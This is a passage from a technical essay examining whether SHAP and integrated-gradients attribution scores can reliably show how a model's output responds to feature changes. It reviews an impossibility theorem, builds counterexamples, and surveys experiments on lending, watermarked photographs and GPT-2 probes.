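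Integrated gradients can give both models the same attribution even though it computes slopes all along the path to the example, including the last stretch, where the models behave oppositely. Take the two models with the baseline at 1 and a score of 1. As the input moves from 1 to 0.2, the rising model's output increases by 1.2, and from 0.2 to 0 it decreases by 0.2. The falling model's output increases by 0.8 and then by another 0.2. The method includes the difference in the last stretch, but it adds the changes together, and both totals are 1. The plain gradient ignores distant inputs and distinguishes the models, with a slope of 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling model.

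Bilodeau and colleagues stress that the converse also holds, so the score cannot be inferred from local behaviour. The rising model behaves in exactly the same way between −0.2 and 0.2 for every $b$, but its score is 1 if $b$ is −6.25 and −1 if $b$ is 6.25. If a lender retrained its model and the output changed only for incomes far from an applicant's own, the applicant's score for income could change sign, even though a small raise would affect the prediction as before.

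### No interactions between features

One score per feature cannot show how features combine, but that limitation does not explain the misleading attributions in this proof, because the models have no interactions. They are generalized additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP recovers the one-feature functions of such a model, even when the features depend on each other. Günther and colleagues call this class the prime example of where SHAP should count as successful.

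These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem. At one example, SHAP recovers the difference between $f_j$ at that point and its baseline average, which doesn't show whether $f_j$ is rising or falling. Scores at many examples would trace out its shape. With $b = 0$, the rising model scores 0.1 at $t = 0.1$ and the falling model scores −0.1, so a second attribution is enough to tell them apart. However, the difference between the scores at 0.1 and 0 is $f(0.1) - f(0)$, which anyone able to run the model could compute without an attribution.

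Explanations that include interactions don't help either. Bordt and von Luxburg introduce $n$-Shapley values, which score groups of up to $n$ features as well as single features. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the scores for groups of two or more are all zero, and the single-feature scores are the ordinary SHAP scores. The rising and falling models therefore have identical $n$-Shapley values for every $n$.

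Trained models can be far from additive. A random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features. A user who knew that a model had strong interactions could exclude the additive counterexamples, and the proof as it stands would no longer apply. But the scores would still not be reliable, because completeness and linearity constrain them less when a model has interactions. Even SHAP and integrated gradients can give different scores for such a model.

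### How simple the counterexamples are

The rising model needs only two ReLU units:

$$f_{\text{rise}}(t) = -0.2 + \max(0,\, t + 0.2) + (b - 1)\max(0,\, t - 0.2).$$

The falling model is the same except that it has $0.2$ in place of $-0.2$, a minus sign in front of the first unit, and $b + 1$ in place of $b - 1$. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that a network with one hidden layer needs at least $p - 1$ units, and never more than $p$, to represent a one-feature function made of $p$ straight pieces. These models have three pieces and two units, so they are about as small as a network with two bends can be.

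There are also infinitely many such pairs of models. If the left side has a slope $a$ instead of being flat, both models score $0.16(a - b)$, so every pair of slopes with the same difference produces the same score. For example, slopes of 0 and −6.25 give a score of 1, as do slopes of 2 and −4.25. Each rising model in this family has a falling counterpart with the same outer slopes and the same score. A test that relies on the score can be right about one only at the expense of the other, so excluding a few odd functions doesn't fix the test.

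A preference for simple models helps only if it excludes most bends. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the rising model is a straight line, while its falling counterpart zigzags. Someone can rule out the zigzag if they know that the model is a straight line, but not if they know only that it has at most three pieces.

A limit on steepness doesn't help in this example. Suppose the user knows that the output never changes by more than 1 per unit of $t$. For either model, the outer slopes must then be between −1 and 1, and the score must be between −0.32 and 0.32. Both models can produce every score in that interval, so the user still can't tell from the score whether the output rises or falls.

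The correction can also use steps instead of a slope, as Günther and colleagues show in a similar proof for sums of decision trees that each use one feature. They set the output on intervals, which can be very narrow, around any finite number of sample points. They then choose one constant for the rest of the feature's range to restore the baseline average. The SHAP scores stay the same, although the predictions at the sample points can be almost anything.

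*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a separate construction to show that SHAP scores can mislead. It addresses the possible objection that earlier examples relied on discrete features and outputs. Its examples include a family of continuous models, indexed by a single parameter, which it argues are also Lipschitz.

### Groups of features

Users often care about several features at once. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a model responds to a whole watermark, which covers many pixels. Theorems B.3 and B.4, in the appendix of Bilodeau and colleagues' paper, extend the argument to groups of features that change together.

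The proof repeats the one-feature construction for each feature in the group. The model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, and each function has its own behaviour near the example and its own slope outside the range. By linearity, adjusting one feature's slope leaves the other features' scores unchanged, so we can set the scores one at a time. The model class must contain these sums, and the baseline must have some weight outside the range of each feature in the group.

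With two features, the rising and falling models can be added in four ways, with one model chosen for each feature. For an example at $(0, 0)$ and a baseline that is uniform between −1 and 1 in each feature, all four sums have the scores $(1, 1)$ if $b$ is −6.25 throughout. But raising both features by 0.1 increases the output by 0.2 if both models are rising, decreases it by 0.2 if both are falling, and leaves it unchanged if there is one of each. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, all with the same ten scores.

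Looking at the whole patch therefore doesn't solve the engineer's problem. Suppose the watermark has 100 pixels, each with a brightness that can range from −1 to 1 and is 0 in the image under study, and the baseline is again uniform. If the model is the sum of 100 rising functions with $b = 0$, every pixel in the watermark scores zero, even though brightening all of them by 0.1 raises the output by 10.

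## Which practical conclusions does the theorem undermine?

Theorem 3.3 applies to any two ways a model might behave near an example. To apply it to a practical decision, one must sort the possible models by which decision would be right for them, then find one behaviour on each side that meets the theorem's assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues do this for recourse and spurious features. They formalize the easiest version of each task, because a method that can't solve the easy version can't solve a harder one. For example, an adviser who doesn't know whether an applicant should raise or lower one feature can't recommend the best combination of changes to several.

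### Recourse

Suppose an applicant can change feature $j$ by up to $\delta$ and wants to raise the output, which here is the probability that the lender approves the loan. Definition 3.7 compares the average output after an increase with the average output after a decrease. The null hypothesis is that increasing the feature is better, and it contains the models for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \nu}\big[f(x_{-j}, X_j) \,\big|\, x_j \le X_j \le x_j + \delta\big] > \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \nu}\big[f(x_{-j}, X_j) \,\big|\, x_j - \delta \le X_j \le x_j\big].$$

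Here $x_{-j}$ means the other features keep their current values, and $\nu$ is a distribution over the values the applicant might reach, such as a uniform one. This distribution can differ from the baseline $\mu$. The alternative contains every other model, including those for which the two averages are equal.

Because the definition uses averages, advice based on the plain gradient can be wrong. Take the one-feature model $f(t) = 100t^3 - t$ at $t = 0$, with $\delta = 0.2$ and a uniform $\nu$. The slope at 0 is −1, so a tiny increase lowers the output. But the output averages 0.1 over the increases and −0.1 over the decreases, so an applicant who expects to make a sizeable change should increase the feature.

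Corollary 3.9 extends the bound to this task. Let $\mathcal{G}_0$ be the models whose output follows a rising straight line within $\delta$ of the example, and $\mathcal{G}_1$ the models whose output follows a falling one. Increasing the feature is better for every model in $\mathcal{G}_0$, so they all belong to the null hypothesis $\mathcal{F}_0$, and the models in $\mathcal{G}_1$ all belong to the alternative $\mathcal{F}_1$. A guarantee that has to hold for more models can't be stronger, so

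$$\text{spec}(\mathcal{F}_0) \le \text{spec}(\mathcal{G}_0) \le 1 - \text{sens}(\mathcal{G}_1) \le 1 - \text{sens}(\mathcal{F}_1),$$

where the middle step is Theorem 3.3. The model class only has to be rich around these two lines, not around every behaviour that the hypotheses allow.

The problem remains even if the adviser ignores close calls and only tries to separate models for which an increase is better by at least $c$ from models for which a decrease is better by at least $c$. With a uniform $\nu$, lines with slopes $c/\delta$ and $-c/\delta$ meet these stricter conditions, and the rest of the argument is the same.

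The paper's appendix has a version of the theorem for changes to several features at once. If an applicant considers both raising their income and paying off debt, the definition compares this combination with its exact opposite, a lower income and more debt. The bound is the same and holds at any example, whereas an earlier theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven on recourse and stability concerns examples near the model's decision boundary.

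### Spurious features

For the watermark, the engineer wants to know whether the output moves when a pixel changes. Definition 3.8 compares models whose output stays exactly constant as feature $j$ increases by up to $\delta$ with models whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere along the way:

$$\mathcal{F}_0:\ \sup_{0 < t \le \delta} |f(x + t e_j) - f(x)| = 0, \qquad \mathcal{F}_1:\ \sup_{0 < t \le \delta} |f(x + t e_j) - f(x)| \ge \varepsilon.$$

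Here $x + te_j$ is the example with $t$ added to feature $j$. Models that respond by less than $\varepsilon$ belong to neither set.

The formula printed in the paper leaves out $f(x)$ and compares the output itself with zero. Taken literally, it would count a model that returns 0.3 for every image as sensitive to the watermark, provided $\varepsilon$ is no more than 0.3. The paper's example of a behaviour for the alternative has the same problem, because it is the constant function $\varepsilon$, which doesn't respond to the feature. With $f(x)$ restored, a flat line can represent the null hypothesis, and a line that rises by $\varepsilon$ over the distance $\delta$ can represent the alternative. Theorem 3.3 covers both lines, so the corollary still follows as it did for recourse.

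The engineer therefore cannot answer the question from either a zero score or a large one, but can still draw a weaker conclusion. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients give a score of zero to any feature that the model does not use, so a nonzero score, if computed exactly, proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. If the engineer wants the model to ignore the watermark everywhere, such a score proves a fault, even if changing the watermark in this image would have no effect. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the model's behaviour within $\delta$ of the example.

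### Trial criteria that are either on or off

Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their theorem to the lung cancer study in which Liu's team took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio. They argue that this inference requires using the scores to distinguish a constant output from one that changes with the criterion, and the theorem shows that the scores can't guarantee this.

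However, the theorem does not strictly cover this case. It assumes continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features that take "more than a few distinct values". An eligibility criterion takes only two, so the proof has no distant values at which to adjust the model. If each criterion's effect on the hazard ratio did not depend on the other criteria, its Shapley value would equal that effect, and a value of zero would mean what Liu's team took it to mean.

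The inference can still fail, but only because criteria interact. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of two criteria, 0.70 with criterion A alone, 0.80 with criterion B alone and 0.90 with both. Adding A lowers the ratio by 0.10 when B is absent and raises it by 0.10 when B is present, so A's Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the ratio from 0.90 to 0.80. In studies of this kind, a researcher needs to check how much the criteria interact, and can do so for one criterion by recomputing the hazard ratio with and without it, alongside the other criteria the trial would actually use.

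### Very small changes

Proposition 3.6 shows that complete and linear methods are unreliable even about very small changes, although the counterexamples rely on what a model does far from the example. It compares models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ within a distance $\delta$ of the example with models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, for instance, the first group changes by at most 0.005 and the second by more than 0.01. A flat line belongs to the first group and a line with a slope of 2 to the second, so Theorem 3.3 again limits the sum of specificity and sensitivity to 1. Making $\delta$ smaller doesn't weaken the result, because it leaves more of the baseline outside the range, as the theorem requires.

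Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with the plain gradient. They state in Proposition 3.5 that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a radius $\delta$ at which a gradient-based test has specificity and sensitivity of 1. The idea is that a slope describes the output well at a small enough distance, so a steeper slope implies a larger change.

The statement puts the choices in an order that its proof does not support. It requires a single radius that works for every model in the class, but the proof starts from one model and picks a radius small enough for that model. To see why this matters, fix any radius $\delta$ and compare the zero function with the parabola

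$$f(z) = c\,(z_j - x_j)^2.$$

The zero function and the parabola $c(t - x)^2$ both have a gradient of zero at $x$, so no test can tell them apart by their gradients there. Within $\delta$ of $x$, the zero function doesn't change, while the parabola changes by $c\delta^2$. If $c$ is greater than $\varepsilon/\delta$, this change is more than $\delta\varepsilon$, and the two models belong to opposite hypotheses. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for example, a parabola with $c = 200$ changes by 0.02, which is above the threshold of 0.01. At a radius of 0.001, the same parabola changes by only 0.0002 and moves to the null hypothesis, where its zero gradient gives the right answer. But any parabola with $c$ greater than 1000 still changes by more than the threshold at that radius, and its gradient at $x$ is also zero.

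Each differentiable model has a radius below which the gradient is right, but no single radius works for every model in a class that contains arbitrarily steep parabolas. The same is true of the class in Proposition 3.6, which contains every piecewise linear function with a gradient at $x$, including functions that are flat up to a distance of $\delta/2$ and then rise arbitrarily steeply. For any fixed radius, the gradient does no better on that class than SHAP does.

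The claim does hold over short distances if there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose that, for every model in the class, the slope in feature $j$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. Over a distance of $\delta$, the output then differs from what the slope at $x$ predicts by at most $M\delta^2/2$. The size of the slope must therefore be at most $\varepsilon/2 + M\delta/2$ for a model in the null hypothesis and greater than $\varepsilon - M\delta/2$ for one in the alternative. If $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/(2M)$, these ranges don't overlap, and a test that rejects when the size of the slope is greater than $3\varepsilon/4$ is always right.

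The contrast with complete and linear methods still holds after this repair. Take a single feature $t$ with the example at 0 and the baseline at 1, and set $\varepsilon = 1$ and $M = 4$, which allows a radius of $1/8$. The zero function and $f(t) = 2t - 2t^2$ both satisfy the limit. Both equal 0 at the example and at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 0 for either function. But the second function changes by about 0.28 within the radius, more than the $1/8$ that puts it in the alternative. Its slope at the example is 2, so the gradient test identifies it correctly.

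### How often the sign is wrong

The results so far concern guarantees and leave open how often a person who trusts the scores would be wrong. Proposition 3.10 gives a simple case in which the answer is often. The models are

$$f(x) = a x^n - x,$$

where $n$ is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and $a$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With only one adjustable number, this class is much too small for Theorem 3.3. The proposition states that at $x = 1$, if the baseline average of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

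Completeness fixes the score, and differentiating the model gives the slope:

$$\phi = a\,(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n) - (1 - \mathbb{E}X), \qquad f'(1) = na - 1.$$

The proof takes the baseline mean $\mathbb{E}X$ to be zero. The score is then positive only if $a$ is greater than $1/(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n)$, which is more than 2, while the slope is positive when $a$ is greater than $1/n$, which is at most 1/2. The signs therefore disagree for every $a$ between 1/2 and 2, and a standard normal draw falls in that interval with probability 0.2858. The signs can't disagree more than half the time, because disagreement requires $a$ to be positive.

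The proposition omits the condition that the baseline mean is zero, and without it the result can fail badly. Let $n = 2$ and let the baseline be the single input 0.8, so that $X^2$ is 0.64, which the stated condition allows. The score is positive when $a > 0.2/0.36 \approx 0.556$, and the slope is positive when $a > 0.5$. Their signs disagree only when $a$ falls between these two numbers, which happens about 2% of the time. If the baseline is instead 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, the average of $X^2$ is still 0.64, but the mean is zero, and the signs disagree about 31% of the time. With this second baseline, the model with $a = 1$ has a slope of 1 at the example but a score of −0.64.

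The 31% error rate is lower than a coin flip's, but almost none of that improvement comes from the sign of the score. With this baseline, the score is positive for only about 0.3% of the models. Someone who ignored the scores and always answered that the output falls would also be wrong about 31% of the time, because $a$ is greater than 0.5 that often.

This result undermines the usual assumption that the output rises exactly when the score is above zero. In such a small class, the score still determines the model completely. With the two-point baseline, it equals $0.36a - 1$, so a user who knows the formula can solve for $a$ and will find that the output rises exactly when the score is above −0.82. In the rich classes of Theorem 3.3, however, no other threshold would do better than zero.

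### The defence that SHAP answers a different question

A careful SHAP user could accept all of this and reply that SHAP is meant to divide up the gap between one prediction and the average prediction, which it does exactly, and was never meant to predict the effect of changes.

Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, takes this view of the method's purpose. In his main example, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, and the average prediction for all apartments in the data is €310,000. He wants to "explain the difference between the actual prediction (€300,000) and the average prediction". One possible explanation is that a nearby park contributed €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000, which adds up to the difference of −€10,000. He addresses the other use in two section titles, "SHAP values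 are different from a 'what-if' analysis" and "SHAP values don't enable user actions".

The wording of the original SHAP paper is compatible with this. Lundberg and Lee describe a score as a feature's importance "for a particular prediction" and start from the need to understand why a model made that prediction. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which Lundberg co-wrote with Dillon, LaRiviere and others, cautions against assuming that tools like SHAP show which features decision makers should manipulate to change outcomes.

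That warning is separate from the theorem. A model can predict well from a feature that has no influence on the outcome, so even perfect knowledge of the model wouldn't show what happens in the world when someone changes that feature. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to lower mortality, but not for a loan applicant who only wants the lender's model to return a different answer. The theorem still applies to the applicant, because it rules out a guaranteed inference from the scores to the model.

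The defence would be more persuasive if people who promote SHAP consistently kept to it. The SHAP package's README describes a plot of one feature's scores across a housing dataset as showing "the change in predicted house price as the latitude changes". This is accurate for a model without interactions, because scores at many examples together show how the feature's contribution varies. But a reader could easily apply the same interpretation to a single score, where it doesn't hold.

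Before the theorem appeared, critics had questioned whether dividing up a prediction is what people need from an explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that such explanations "fail to serve their desired purpose in general". In *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a set of slides for American insurance regulators, Sheh distinguishes explanations that justify a decision from those that teach people how a model behaves. A justification can be valid for one decision but not after a slight change in the features, while a teaching explanation lets people predict the model's behavior across some range of inputs. Sheh adds that it can be impossible to tell from the outside which kind one has.

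The defence correctly describes what SHAP computes, but it doesn't justify the conclusions that people have drawn from the scores, such as the claim that a trial criterion has no effect. Both the defence and the theorem imply that those conclusions need separate support. The defence also removes one reason for preferring complete methods. Molnar finds gradients harder to interpret because they don't add up to the prediction. That objection is sensible if the aim is to divide the prediction among the features, but not if the aim is to know how a small change in a feature would affect the prediction.

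### What a score means in an additive model

The itemised account is easiest to interpret when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Under completeness and linearity, the score $\phi_j$ is then the feature's contribution at the example minus its average contribution on the baseline. The score therefore compares this apartment with other apartments, not with a slightly altered version of itself.

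Suppose the apartment model is additive and each floor adds €5,000 to the predicted price. If the average apartment in the data is on the second floor, a second-floor apartment gets a score of zero for its floor. The score correctly shows that the floor makes this apartment neither cheaper nor more expensive than average. But the model would predict a price €5,000 higher for the same apartment one floor up, so even in a linear model a zero score doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

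The cat ban's score of −€50,000 similarly isn't the amount the owner would gain by lifting the ban. If half the apartments in the data ban cats, the feature's average contribution is halfway between its two possible contributions, so lifting the ban would raise the predicted price by €100,000. If only a tenth ban cats, it would raise the price by about €56,000. In an additive model, the sign of a two-valued feature's score reliably shows whether switching the value would raise or lower the prediction, provided both values occur in the baseline, but calculating the size of the change from the score also requires knowing how common each value is.

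In an additive model, the score does describe the effect of one hypothetical change. Replacing the feature's value with a random draw from the baseline, and leaving everything else alone, would change the output by $-\phi_j$ on average. This supports a bank telling a rejected applicant that their income counted against them compared with the baseline applicants' incomes, but not that a slightly higher income would help, since the approval probability could be flat or even falling around their current income.

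This interpretation also fails when features interact. In the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, $x_1$ has a score of 3, but replacing it with its baseline value of 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0.

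## Do attributions beat guessing on trained models?

Training might produce only models for which attribution scores are a good guide in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

Some trained models behave oddly around ordinary examples. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to predict which borrowers would repay a loan. The model rejected one applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have reversed the decision, but cutting it further to 55% would not. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, changing income alone would win approval only if it fell by at least 581. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show a random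 forest in which increasing a person's working hours first moves them into the better class and then, with more hours, moves them back out. These cases show that training can produce such models, but not how often attribution scores mislead people about them.

### The 2022 experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on five tabular datasets and standard convolutional networks, a common design for images, on three image datasets.

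| Dataset | What the network predicts | Average test result |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | Origin of a wine | 100% correct |
| Credit | Credit approval | 80% correct |
| Chess | Outcome of a chess position | 99% correct |
| E. coli | Location of a protein in the cell | 85% correct |
| Abalone | Age of a shellfish | Mean squared error 4.5 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digit | 99% correct |
| Fashion-MNIST | Type of clothing | 90% correct |
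| CIFAR-10 | Object in a small photograph | 80% correct |

For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and drew 20 test examples. They computed SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME for every example in every network.

They found the true answers by running the networks. To test a feature of an example, they made 20 copies of the example that differed only in that feature, with values evenly spaced from 10% of the feature's range below the original to 10% above it. For recourse, increasing the feature was the right advice if the average output was larger over the higher values than over the lower ones. For spurious features, they calculated the variance of the output over the 20 copies and counted the feature as sensitive if this variance was above the 80th percentile of the variances calculated the same way for 100 other examples.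 They tested every non-categorical feature in the tabular datasets and a sample of ten pixels in the images.

Bilodeau and colleagues turned attribution scores into answers by applying a threshold. For recourse, the rule was to increase a feature if its score was above the threshold. For spurious features, the rule was to call a feature sensitive if the absolute value of its score was above the threshold. They tried 40 thresholds for each rule and plotted the results as receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves.

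A ROC curve plots the share of true cases a rule catches against its false alarm rate as the rule's threshold changes. Suppose the rule flags every feature whose absolute score is above the threshold. Two sensitive features score 0.9 and 0.4, and two that are not sensitive score 0.6 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 catches half of the sensitive features with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.5 adds one false alarm and catches no more sensitive features. At 0.3, the rule catches both sensitive features and still has one false alarm. A perfect rule reaches the top left corner of the plot, and random guessing gives the diagonal.

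The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen sensitive feature scores higher than a randomly chosen insensitive one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In this example the AUC is 0.75, because the sensitive feature scores higher in three of the four possible pairs.

These curves use average rates over features and examples, not the theorem's worst cases, so a curve on the diagonal means the rule is no better than guessing even on average.

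SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than a baseline of zeros, which in the tabular data was each feature's average. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables can be simple enough for the local slope to predict the effect of a larger change. They found similar results when they varied the feature by 1% to 50% of its range.

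### How much the 2022 results prove

The paper reports its results as curves without AUC values, so it is hard to tell a useless score from a slightly useful one. With about ten features and 20 examples, each network's curve is based on roughly 200 decisions. Even if these were independent, an AUC of 0.58 would be hard to distinguish from 0.5.

The definition of "sensitive" is also relative. About a fifth of features count as sensitive in every dataset, even if no feature has much effect or nearly all do. An engineer who wants to know whether a watermark changes a diagnosis needs a threshold in units of the model's output.

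More seriously, the recourse rule ignores whether the feature is above or below its baseline value. In a linear model, the SHAP score $w_j(x_j - m_j)$ changes sign when the feature crosses its baseline average $m_j$, although the coefficient $w_j$ stays the same. Suppose half of a model's coefficients are 1, half are −1, and the examples are spread symmetrically around the average. The scores then have the same distribution for both coefficient values, so the ROC curve is exactly the diagonal. Yet dividing each score by $x_j - m_j$ would recover every coefficient.

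This probably explains part of the baseline effect. If the baseline is each feature's minimum, $x_j - m_j$ is never negative, so in a linear model the score has the right sign unless the feature is at its minimum, where the score is zero. It may also explain part of the gradient's advantage on tabular data, since the gradient doesn't include the factor $x_j - m_j$. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because other researchers had used SHAP and integrated gradients this way. The tabular experiments are therefore good evidence against reading a positive score as a reason to increase a feature, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information about trained networks.

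The sign problem can't explain the poor results of integrated gradients on images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the baseline is black. But single pixels are a hard test, partly because one pixel has little effect on a network's output. When Bilodeau and colleagues changed a pixel by less than 1% of the range, the computed output didn't change. SHAP was also too slow to compute for each pixel, so the software blocked out groups of pixels together, and a pixel's score partly reflects its neighbours. Users of image attributions usually look at regions, which later experiments test more directly.

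### Lending decisions

American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many choose those reasons with SHAP or LIME. Cheon and colleagues tested whether knowing those reasons would help applicants get approved. On three public lending datasets, they trained boosted trees and logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final conversion to a probability. For each rejected applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores. They then checked whether any permitted change to each feature could reverse the decision by itself.

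The table gives percentages of all rejected applicants. The last column is for lists that leave out features nobody can change, such as age.

| Dataset and model | One feature could reverse the decision | SHAP lists such a feature | SHAP lists one, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, logistic | 41.0 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Home equity loans, trees | 25.3 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| German credit, logistic | 74.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
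| German credit, trees | 68.2 | 0.9 | 32.7 |
| Give Me Credit, logistic | 72.4 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Credit, trees | 76.0 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

In the first row, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contain no feature that would help, partly because 59% of the applicants had no such feature to list. A fairer measure counts only the applicants whom a single change could help. Among them, SHAP restricted to changeable features lists a helpful one for 72% and 81% in the home equity data, 47% and 48% in the German data, and 92% and 91% in the third dataset.

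Cheon and colleagues didn't compare these lists with random ones, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The German data has nine changeable features, and applicants whom one change could help had about 1.8 useful features on average. Four changeable features picked at random would include a useful one for at least 57% of them, so SHAP did worse than guessing. By the same calculation, random lists would include a useful feature for at most 58% in the home equity data and 69% in the third dataset, where SHAP did clearly better.

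This is some of the better evidence for SHAP, though on a different question from the 2022 one. Cheon and colleagues allowed changes of any permitted size and tested only whether the list included a useful feature, not which way to move it. Half of the models were linear, so the theorem would not apply to them.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models given SHAP values could predict the direction in which a forecast would change. They trained boosted trees to forecast a household's weekly electricity use, then changed the three features with the largest SHAP values for each of 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 saw the SHAP values, the features and the forecasting model's accuracy, and predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. They were right 53.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.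 However, the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks, so always answering "higher" would have been right 46.7% of the time. The difference is small for 120 judgments. The experiment also didn't test the language models without SHAP values, and they could have guessed from the features alone that higher recent consumption leads to a higher forecast.

A feature with a large score may also have no single direction. *φ-Table* (2025) uses synthetic data from a known formula, ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value, and fits a linear model to find the direction of each top feature. The linear fit always finds the correct sign for the truly linear features, but many of the other top-ranked features have no clear direction.

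Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, offer a possible reason why tabular models are easier to explain than image models. They propose training an additive model on the same data and trusting SHAP if the additive model is as accurate as the original. Additive models often come close on tabular data, but they were far behind at identifying birds in photographs. The check helps detect interactions, but passing it doesn't mean that a single score shows whether the model's output rises or falls with a feature, because the rising and falling models with identical scores are both additive.

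### Watermarks in photographs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions reveal that a network has learned to rely on a watermark. They prepared three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the animal. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. For each version they trained networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starts per split.

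The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The second group scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

The attributions hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance each method gave to the watermarked area compared with the average for the image. The area received about twice the average in all three groups when a watermark was present, and about the average when it was not. The presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in this measure for integrated gradients and 63% for Gradient SHAP, a faster approximation. Whether the network had trained with a predictive or an uninformative watermark explained only 2% for either method. The watermark received the most importance in networks that had never seen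 one in training.

The factor $x_j - m_j$ may be responsible here too, because with a black baseline it is larger for brighter pixels. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the images looked the same and the networks performed about as well. But Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the two groups trained with watermarks.

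An engineer who found a bright watermark in one of these attributions would therefore learn very little about whether the network relied on it. The study gives less direct evidence about local behaviour, because it didn't measure how each network's output changed when the watermark was added to a given image. A network that has learned to discount an uninformative watermark still has to process those pixels, so its output may respond to them. Clark and colleagues also used the absolute values of the scores, which don't show whether the watermark pushed the shortcut networks towards "dog".

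### Inside language models

Tests on language models mostly concern internal features or whole words, since raising a word by 10% has no obvious meaning. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from these features, and computed attributions for the probes. To measure real effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

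Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matched the order of the effects across 116 features. It is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. For a probe with one hidden layer, the correlation with the size of the effect was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for integrated gradients, weak but statistically significant. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.157 and −0.046, neither significant. The attribution methods agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right about GPT-2.

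Results for a linear probe suggest that the attributions' poor performance may be partly, but not fully, explained by the fact that they describe the probe while the effects come from GPT-2 itself. The linear probe's plain coefficients had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects, while its SHAP scores had −0.054. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences, so positive and negative distances from the baseline largely cancelled. Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better, but their average correlation was still below 0.15.

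They also edited sentences to add or remove sentiment and tested whether attributions could identify the internal features that had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for removals. A likely reason for the lower AUC is that removing a word switches features off, which leaves them near their usual baseline value, so they get small scores.

Attributions do better when the change being studied resets features to their baseline values. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the highest-scoring words with blanks and measures how much accuracy falls. Blanking the words that integrated gradients scores highest causes large losses on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, because the method picks out explicit terms, although it tends to miss words that matter through context.

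The strongest result for integrated gradients comes from Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked two language models to judge ethical disputes, with or without a hint that the author was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to edit each model's internal activity at every word or symbol, so that a model without the hint would respond as if it had been given one, and vice versa. They used integrated gradients to score how much each edit contributed to this imitation. To check the scores, they removed one edit at a time and measured how much worse the imitation became.

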